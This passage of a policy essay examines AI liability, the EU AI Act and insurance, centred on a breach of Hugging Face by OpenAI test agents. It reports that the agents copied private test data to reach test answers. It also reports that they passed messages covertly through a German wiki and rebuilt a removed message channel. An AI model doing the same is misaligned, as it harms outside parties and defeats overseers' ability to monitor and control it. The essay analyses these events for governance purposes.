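Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

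Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

The argument is persuasive for the unreleased model, but the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general release on July 9. A few days later, agents running on that model copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that these agents ran on a test version with fewer safeguards. Even so, it would be odd if a developer could escape the duty by removing a marketed model's safeguards.

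The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act does not explain what happens when a closed test becomes a real-world one by mistake. The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such cases. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute reads the existing law more broadly and denies that it leaves a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world.

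The Commission's position gives it room to act, but if any internal use might count as marketing, companies cannot tell which of their experiments the Act covers until after an incident.

### The German wiki

A second incident has already tested the reporting duty. For about two months in spring 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, weeks after its leadership learned of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

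OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do. He would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and months had passed since the agents took over the site.

The wiki was an accident and a minor loss of control, but apparently not a data breach, since nothing was stolen. This makes it hard to tell which reporting deadline applies. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It has no obvious deadline for unintended agent behavior that does no measurable damage. OpenAI may also have had the same argument about unreleased models as in the Hugging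 Face case, but it has not publicly said whether that argument applies.

OpenAI promised to publish its own framework for disclosing such events and called for industry-wide standards. Such standards would help, but companies can only report events they have noticed.

### The response in Washington

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained with at least $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. Fines could reach $20 million a day, far more than under SB 53.

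The shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference to Hugging Face. OpenAI could already stop its tests, and it started doing so on the day of its alert, but it didn't know in time that it needed to. The bill's reporting duty is more useful, particularly if it covers early signs like those in May.

*OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for mandatory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. In September members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee sent questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

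The breach also complicated the case for restricting powerful models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because examining an attack looks much like preparing one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. Delangue saw this as an argument for open models. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models anyway, and told Kahn and Forlini that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them". By that reasoning, a government that limits access to hacking tools would have to provide some of the defense itself.

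### A warning, or a door left open

Many AI safety researchers saw the breach as a sign of worse to come. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called it clear evidence that society does not know how to make such agents fully safe. He expected more powerful ones soon. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed a call for an international ban on superintelligence and compared frontier models to biological weapons.

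Klonick drew nearly the opposite lesson. She thought OpenAI had presented an ordinary security failure as a feat of its technology, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". The company had turned off its safeguards and set up its containment badly. Several security specialists agreed, including Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick concluded that Congress should "regulate the door". She also warned that a poor choice would be hard to undo, citing Europe's cookie notices, which remain although few people think they work.

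The August findings support a good part of the argument Klonick made in July. OpenAI had effective monitors but did not run them on these tests. It also found that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 under the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT. A rule requiring those precautions during internal tests would be a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, and people could support it without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

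But some of the findings are hard to explain by lax security alone. In early July, OpenAI's engineers removed the agents' message channel without realizing its significance, and the agents set up another within days. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong but continued because others were doing it, while a few refused to take part. Ordinary software does not look for another route after someone closes the first. Safety rules for internal tests therefore have to account for the possibility that a system will work against them, which is closer to what the safety researchers had been saying.

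None of this is good evidence about extinction risk. The agents were trying to get test answers, interfered with one another, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down. The outside investigators also had only six days, covered a narrow part of the episode, and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed or misread evidence.

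## Which harms courts can hear and make someone pay for

A lawsuit for damages generally needs five things: an injury that has already happened, an identifiable victim, a cause the victim can prove, a defendant who can legally be sued, and enough money to pay the award. The four kinds of risk differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements.

| Test | Accident | Data breach | Authoritarian use | Existential threat |
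|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury has happened | Usually obvious | Disputed if nobody has misused the data | Yes, but often secret | No |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | Usually, from the company's logs | Often known only to the government | Everyone, so nobody in particular |
| Provable cause | Usually, with logs and experts | Hard to tie a later theft to one breach | Hard while the records are secret | Nothing to trace yet |
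| Defendant open to suit | Yes | Yes | Often immune | Yes, while there are courts |
| Defendant able to pay | Usually, with insurance | Usually, since most awards are small | Yes | No |

None of these tests measures how bad the harm is. Size matters only to the last test, where a larger harm makes the victims' case weaker because it is harder to pay for. The crash in Florida killed one person and led to a $243 million verdict against Tesla. In Xinjiang, officials sent more than 15,000 people flagged by a computer system to detention centers in a single week, and those people had no realistic chance of winning damages. Much of the difference in legal weight between these harms therefore comes from the remedy available.

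The tests usefully keep courts from making people pay for harm that never happens, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone may turn out to be smaller than people fear. A risk's failure to meet the tests may therefore be weak evidence about how likely the harm is, but it is no evidence about how severe the harm would be. Lawmakers can create a remedy where courts offer none. For example, American courts often turn away people whose data has leaked, but European regulators can fine the company without waiting for anyone to prove a loss.

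Governments can usually afford to pay damages. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *The limits of liability* (2024) that even if governments gave up their immunity, the threat of damages would do little to change officials' decisions, because officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Weil is probably the most committed advocate of using lawsuits to control AI risk, so this concession carries some weight.

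Some harms would fail the tests even with a rich private defendant. Suppose Meta openly released a model and Chinese developers learned enough from it to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI might then rush out a dangerous system. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives this as an example of a harm for which no court would plausibly hold Meta liable, because the chain of causes is too long.

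### When the harm is larger than the company

Economists call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it fails the last test, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000, because nobody can collect the other $70,000.

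The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Suppose its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is

0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is

0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The company would refuse to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $1 billion a year to everyone else.

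In Shavell's model, society does best with the level of care *x* that minimizes

x + p(x) × h

where *x* is also the cost of that care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident when people take that much care, and *h* the harm. An injurer with assets *y* instead minimizes

x + p(x) × (the smaller of y and h)

When an injurer's assets (*y*) are smaller than the harm it could cause (*h*), it takes too little care and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

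Even technology companies worth trillions of dollars can face this problem, because much of that value is the price of their shares, which would fall steeply after a catastrophe, just when the victims wanted to collect. And once a company expects to go bankrupt, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would already bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance.

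Extinction is the limiting case. No court would sit afterward, so the expected liability for that outcome is zero however rich the developer is.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. If a system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the victims would receive punitive damages based on that possible catastrophe.

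The main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

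A follow-up post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion. *C_P* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C_T* is the expected total of all harm the company could pay for. In the clinical trial, the first fraction is $100,000 ÷ $10 million, or one hundredth.

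The second fraction compares injuries by how closely they are linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the chance of a particular injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, *E_P* is 1. If they reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, *E_P* is 0.2. *E_A* is the average for all the injuries. A participant whose injury was half as closely linked as average would receive $10 million instead of $20 million. This part of the formula is meant to stop companies from suppressing small, visible failures while leaving the larger danger alone.

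A jury would base *N* on expert tests of the model. Experts might estimate a 2% chance that the system was capable of a certain kind of attack and a 10% chance that it would carry one out if it could, which gives the 0.2% in the example. The jury would add up the possible catastrophes, using only what the company knew or should have known when it deployed the system.

These estimates are the weakest part of the plan. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects them to vary so much from court to court that companies may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Appeals courts might also overturn the awards. Each participant's punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times or more are constitutional. Most states also require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that there is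 no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that has not happened.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, even an unstated one. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can study an actual failure. Legislatures could also change the rules on punitive damages. Weil's reply is a fair answer to the charge of guesswork, although a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year and a $2 billion judgment is much harder to undo.

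The largest risks could also leave a company owing more than it can pay. Weil would charge a company that created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction a millionth of the cost of extinction. At $10 million a life, somewhat below the figures American agencies use, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. A company worth $100 billion could just about pay. If the chance were one in 100,000, the company would owe $800 billion and would again be judgment-proof, because it could not pay most of what it owed.

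The plan also depends on small failures happening before large ones. Weil accepts that the threat of punitive damages will not deter companies that think such warnings are unlikely. The Hugging Face breach suggests that some warnings do occur. It also shows that a victim may prefer to stay on good terms with the company responsible rather than sue, though the prospect of a very large award would make that less likely.

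### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Most people harmed by AI would now have to prove negligence, which means identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil considers negligence extremely difficult to prove for advanced AI, partly because courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, a company that follows the usual practices could escape liability for the harm it causes.

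American courts already apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

AI could fail either condition. Porcaro, who wants courts to apply the rule to advanced AI, admits that it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data. The second condition depends on whether a court defines the activity as training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do, or using them, which a great many people do. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should abandon this condition because it exempts common activities such as construction and railroads no matter how dangerous they are.

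Strict liability has a clear advantage over negligence for a technology that nobody fully understands, because it gives companies a reason to look for better precautions than the established ones. A company that adopts the established precautions avoids liability under negligence, but under strict liability it still pays for the harm they fail to prevent.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Other critics fear that it will slow innovation, but Weil argues that it discourages a project only when the project's risks exceed its expected benefits. If a project has wide benefits that its developer cannot charge for, Weil would have the government subsidize it directly instead of excusing the developer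 from paying for the harm it causes.

In Shavell's 1986 model, strict liability can produce less care than negligence does when the injurer could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose the company worth $100 billion could halve its 0.1% risk for $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, so it would not spend the money. Under negligence, if courts treated the precaution as reasonable care, the company would escape liability by taking it. It would spend $80 million to save $100 million, and the expected harm to everyone would fall by $500 million.

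This only works if a court can tell what reasonable care is, which Weil doubts. But it does mean that strict liability alone is a poor answer to a trillion-dollar risk. Weil's proposal adds punitive damages and compulsory insurance, and Weil was still defending that combination in a February 2026 talk, according to Harvard College (2026).

### Compulsory insurance

A company whose assets are small compared with the harm it could cause also has little reason to insure against all of that harm. If a company worth $100 billion bought $1 trillion of insurance, 90% of the premium would go toward losses it would never have had to bear. Some of these proposals therefore make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

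Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains how compulsory insurance can help. For example, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the $10,000 of expected harm, and the person may decide that the activity isn't worth it. They also have more reason to take care, because reducing the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

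But that saving exists only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and a fully insured customer has no financial reason to take care. Insurers can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but not how well a nuclear plant trains its staff. AI companies take precautions of both kinds. An insurer could have confirmed that OpenAI owned software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but would have had much more trouble finding out that the software was not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

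Insurers also lack the money to cover a trillion-dollar loss, so the state has a role. The usual model for that role is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. It requires plant operators to carry insurance up to a limit and caps their liability, so the public in effect bears the risk of any larger loss.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this arrangement to AI. The developers of frontier models, and nobody else in the supply chain, would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure themselves up to a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets can be an improvement, even though it may appear to favor the industry.

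Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which higher liability would probably lead to little extra care. A cap at that level would raise the company's expected liability in the running example from $100 million to $200 million, still far below the $1 billion of expected harm.

The nuclear case also suggests that insurers can do more than set prices. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialist engineers to inspect plants. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to police itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

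Weil thinks the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, is the wrong model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators could write strict rules and let the public bear the small remaining risk. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A liability cap would shift that risk to the public, which makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but much less if it is to prevent the catastrophe.

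Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk it takes on. Under Price-Anderson, the government's fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running the plant more safely. Trout would instead have the government charge AI developers for each training run according to its estimated danger. If the government took on the remaining $800 billion in the example, the fee would be 0.1% of that, or $800 million. Together with the $200 million for insured losses, the company would face the full $1 billion.

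The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Each expert would also predict what the others would say, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly if most others do too. Trout accepts that the system needs more testing. Developers also have a reason to give low answers, and one fix is to leave out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

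The promise to compensate victims would be worthless after human extinction, because the government would be gone too. The fee could still work, since the company pays it beforehand. In that case the scheme is a tax on risk, and its success depends largely on whether experts can estimate a danger nobody has experienced.

### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers do not always make their customers more careful. Some have set prices too low to win business, and others have taught customers to tick boxes or hide information. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain when insurers help. Trout starts with what makes companies careless, such as a lack of assets, a race for customers or overconfident founders, and then asks whether an insurer can reduce that carelessness by more than the insurance adds to it, since insured companies have less reason to be careful.

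By this test, insurance can help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. A company loses customers when it sells a faulty product, but may lose few when it endangers people who aren't its customers. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI and doesn't expect the market to correct them.

A law that required every AI company to buy general insurance would probably do little. Trout prefers a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialist insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by a single company would not qualify, because it would have little reason to be strict with its parent. A single insurer for all these developers could fund safety research without competitors benefiting for free, but it would also face no competition if it did the job badly.

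Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea but did not fund the research. The conclusion is still quite demanding, because it rules out the simplest form of mandate. It relies heavily on the example of the nuclear industry, where an insurer can learn a plant's design and inspect it for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year.

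Developers could also insure each other. Under "shared residual liability", other frontier companies would help pay what the one responsible could not. University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) published a proposal of this kind, which could supplement commercial insurance. If five companies worth $100 billion each shared liability this way, up to $500 billion would be available instead of $100 billion, though that would still cover only half of a trillion-dollar loss. Each company would also have a reason to watch the others.

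### The case for acting in advance

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an early paper by Shavell, compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. For existential threats, the points about payment and lawsuits clearly favor regulation. The point about knowledge favors liability, because AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either.

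Kolt (2024) argues for regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, whose title borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that few people see coming. AI companies do not pay for harm that is spread across society, and they are under pressure to release better models than their competitors. Kolt reports that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. Because nobody can predict which danger will arrive first, Kolt wants governments to try several unrelated policies at once, keep testing them, choose ones they can expand quickly, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

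Part of Kolt's criticism of early proposals, such as the draft EU AI Act, is out of date because the final Act has rules for general-purpose models. But the point about incentives does not depend on any particular draft.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and argues that "normal legal methods" will not be enough. She thinks governments need new institutions before they can write good rules. The first would be a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested a model and what dangers they knew of. Businesses could not lawfully buy an unregistered model, so the government could quickly take a dangerous one off the market by suspending its registration.

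The second would be a register of AI agents, which would help victims find someone to sue. A person harmed by a delivery company can look up its legal address, but a person whose supplier turns out to be an AI agent may not know who sent it. Hadfield would require each agent to have a traceable identity linked to a responsible person or company, and thinks the law may eventually let people sue agents directly, as they can sue corporations. A register would be useful in ordinary commerce, but it would have helped less at Hugging Face, because an intruder would not disclose its registration.

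Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a market for regulation. The government would set a goal, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Government-licensed private regulators would then compete to design the necessary tests and apply them to AI companies. One risk is that they would compete by being lenient. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that misses the government's goals would lose its license and all its customers. The threat of losing a license is strong if officials can tell that the goal has been missed, as they could with car crashes, but a lenient regulator and a good one might have identical records until a catastrophe happens.

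Defenders of existing law think all this is premature. Forecasts about technology are often wrong, and a law based on a bad forecast can be hard to repeal. Large companies may also shape such a law to suit themselves, or officials may enforce it unfairly. Judges can instead adapt old principles to new facts one case at a time. The Tesla verdict and California's use of nuisance law against OpenAI show that old law can apply to new technology.

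This argument is convincing for accidents, which regularly bring new cases to court and so let courts correct their mistakes. It is less convincing for a harm that might happen without smaller ones first. Courts cannot announce in advance how they will rule, and the first appeal in the Tesla case was still undecided more than seven years after the crash.

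## How regulators weigh an unknown chance of a very large loss

Regulators who act before anyone gets hurt must decide whether a rule is worth its cost. In the United States they mostly use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected gains and losses in dollars. Every president since Ronald Reagan has required it for major rules, and a White House office reviews the results. The method works well for car brakes and air pollution, where agencies have decades of data, but much less well for human extinction, where the loss is enormous and nobody knows the probability.

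### How agencies put a price on a life

Agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths using the "value of a statistical life", which is now about $13 million. They estimate it from what people will pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. A brake standard that cost $500 million a year and saved 60 lives a year would pass a cost-benefit test, because 60 × $13 million is $780 million.

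Agencies also discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the longer people have to wait for it. One reason is that money invested today would grow in the meantime. White House guidance from 2003, which the Trump administration brought back in 2025, uses yearly rates of 3% and 7%. Preventing $1 million of harm 30 years from now is worth about $412,000 today at the 3% rate and about $131,000 at the 7% rate.

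### What the arithmetic does with extinction

About 340 million people live in the United States. If they all died, the loss would be

340 million × $13 million = $4.4 quadrillion

Even a 0.1% chance of this amounts to an expected loss of $4.4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. A rule that removed the danger would be worth almost any cost. If the chance were one in a million, the rule would still be worth $4.4 billion, not counting people who live abroad or have yet to be born.

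Discounting greatly changes the result. The table shows the present value of removing a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies.

| When the deaths would happen | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | $4.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $150 billion |
| In 100 years | $4.4 trillion | $230 billion | $5 billion |

A 7% annual discount rate reduces the present value of a loss a century from now almost a thousandfold, but the guidance lets agencies try a lower rate for rules that affect future generations.

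Officials have good reasons to distrust figures like these. The $13 million comes from people's choices about small risks, and it may mean little when everyone's life is at stake. The total of $4.4 quadrillion is well over 100 times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it.

The result also depends almost entirely on the probability. If one adviser thinks the chance is 0.1% and another thinks it is one in a million, their answers differ by a factor of 1,000, and no accident record can show who is right. An agency that accepted such guesses would have trouble rejecting any rule whose supporters could describe how extinction might happen without it. A company could then challenge the rule in court, where the agency would need evidence for its guess.

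Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, still thought the method could help. In *Catastrophe* (2004), a book about asteroids, bioterrorism and other disasters, Posner suggested running the calculation backward. Dividing what the government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause gives the probability that the spending implies. Suppose the United States spent $100 million a year to prevent extinction by AI, and this was enough to remove the danger. The implied probability would be

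$100 million ÷ $4.4 quadrillion = about 1 in 44 million a year

Anyone who thinks the chance is higher than that should want to spend more, provided the extra money would do some good.

### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A car insurer deals mostly with risk, but a regulator weighing the chance that AI causes human extinction faces uncertainty. Multiplying a loss by its probability is much harder to defend when the probability is a guess.

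The law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews cost-benefit analyses under President Obama, criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The principle is that regulators should act against a danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein argued that acting also creates dangers, so a rule against taking any chances would forbid both acting and not acting. He suggested a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign.

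Arbel and colleagues, the law professors who want official approval of AI systems before release, apply this to AI. They observe that skeptics doubt AI's dangers because nobody can predict them, but that its benefits are just as hard to predict. They also draw on Sunstein's later work to argue for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, regulators would try to prevent plausible worst cases without waiting years or decades for better estimates of the odds.

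They also cite Posner, but the passage they quote is about bioterrorism. In it, he calls only for "serious consideration" of more prevention, which is a much weaker position than maximin.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can either regulate AI or leave it alone, and that AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous. The numbers below are invented and represent the total value to society in each case.

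| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 80 | −10 |
| Leave it alone | 100 | −10,000 |

If AI is benign, regulation reduces the benefits by 20 because some useful products arrive late or never. If AI is dangerous, regulation prevents nearly all of the loss.

Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. Regulating has the higher expected value when

80 × (1 − p) − 10 × p > 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p

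which simplifies to

p > 20 ÷ 10,010, or about 0.2%

If the chance of a very large loss is 0.1%, regulating AI has an expected value of about 79.9 and leaving it alone 89.9, so a government going by expected value would leave it alone. At 1%, regulating is worth 79.1 and leaving it alone −1, so the same government would regulate.

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, so its result doesn't depend on *p*. The worst outcome is −10 with regulation and −10,000 without it, so regulating is the better choice under maximin even if *p* is one in a trillion.

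The example also suggests that a regulator doesn't need an exact probability, only a judgment about whether *p* is above or below 0.2%. Agencies already use a similar method called break-even analysis. For rules against terrorism, the Department of Homeland Security has calculated how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

However, the break-even point depends heavily on how well the regulation works. If it prevented only 1% of the loss, making the bad outcome −9,900, *p* would have to exceed about 17% for regulating to make sense. Regulating would still be the maximin choice, since −9,900 is better than −10,000.

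### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who object to restricting access to advanced AI, argued that nobody can say what *p* is. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, looks at the ways a forecaster might justify an estimate.

Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

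In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts and experienced forecasters spent several months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

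Both medians are above the break-even point in the worked example, but the low estimate among the experienced forecasters is below it. The policy could therefore depend on which group regulators believe.

Track records do little to show how well a forecaster judges very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same except that they never go below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high, but the usual scoring rules penalize such errors on rare events very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common rule and about a trillion under another.

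They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that other biases might push the estimates down but don't examine them, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. In their view, a liberal state should not impose restrictions based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

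That last argument is about politics, and better forecasts would only partly answer it. The statistical argument is strong against anyone who treats 3% as a measurement, but less strong against a regulator who only wants to know whether the danger is too large to ignore. As one reader commented under the essay, uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident, as Narayanan and Kapoor are, that restricting AI development would probably make it worse.

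Another reader raised the more practical problem that a regulator needs to know how much a rule would change the danger, and can't learn this from the probability of extinction alone.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a second reason for doubting the danger, which does not depend on forecasting. They compare two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10% forecast of nuclear war is different because whether war happens depends largely on choices that nobody has made yet.

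They group catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a harmful goal on a huge scale, with the asteroid. They call it "speculative" because research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that behaved this way would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions.

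The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument, because OpenAI's agents did their damage while they were still in testing. But the breach was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute the broader view that society usually catches such failures while they are small.

The argument also does not extend to laws against harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship.

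### Tokson's reply

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that regulators often act without knowing the exact odds, as they have on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He also thinks that barring any restriction that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a large share of existing law.

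American case law gives him some support. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, the Supreme Court set aside a workplace limit because the safety agency had not shown that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying would plainly not be significant, while one in a thousand might be. But it said the agency did not need anything like scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific thought supported them. A regulator could meet that standard for benzene with studies of exposed workers, but it is less clear what evidence would meet it for AI.

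Tokson also thinks forecasters can estimate the probability in parts, by multiplying the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that it then acts against human interests, and the chance that this leads to extinction. Each part has some precedent. Computers already beat people at many tasks, AI systems already do things their makers did not want, and invasive species have wiped out native ones.

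Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered animal extinctions and objected that they reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tokson's method partly avoids this, because he uses them only for the last step. But errors multiply along with the probabilities:

| Forecaster | AI exceeds humans | It acts against human interests | Extinction follows | Result |
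|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Pessimist | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

These invented forecasters disagree by a factor of 4 to 10 at each step and by a factor of 200 in their final results, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.2% break-even point. The method is still useful because it shows where they disagree.

Tokson overstates one piece of evidence when he writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. In the largest survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so it was a bare majority at most. The median answer was 5% or 10%. That would still be far too high to ignore if the researchers were even roughly right, but most had no particular expertise in forecasting.

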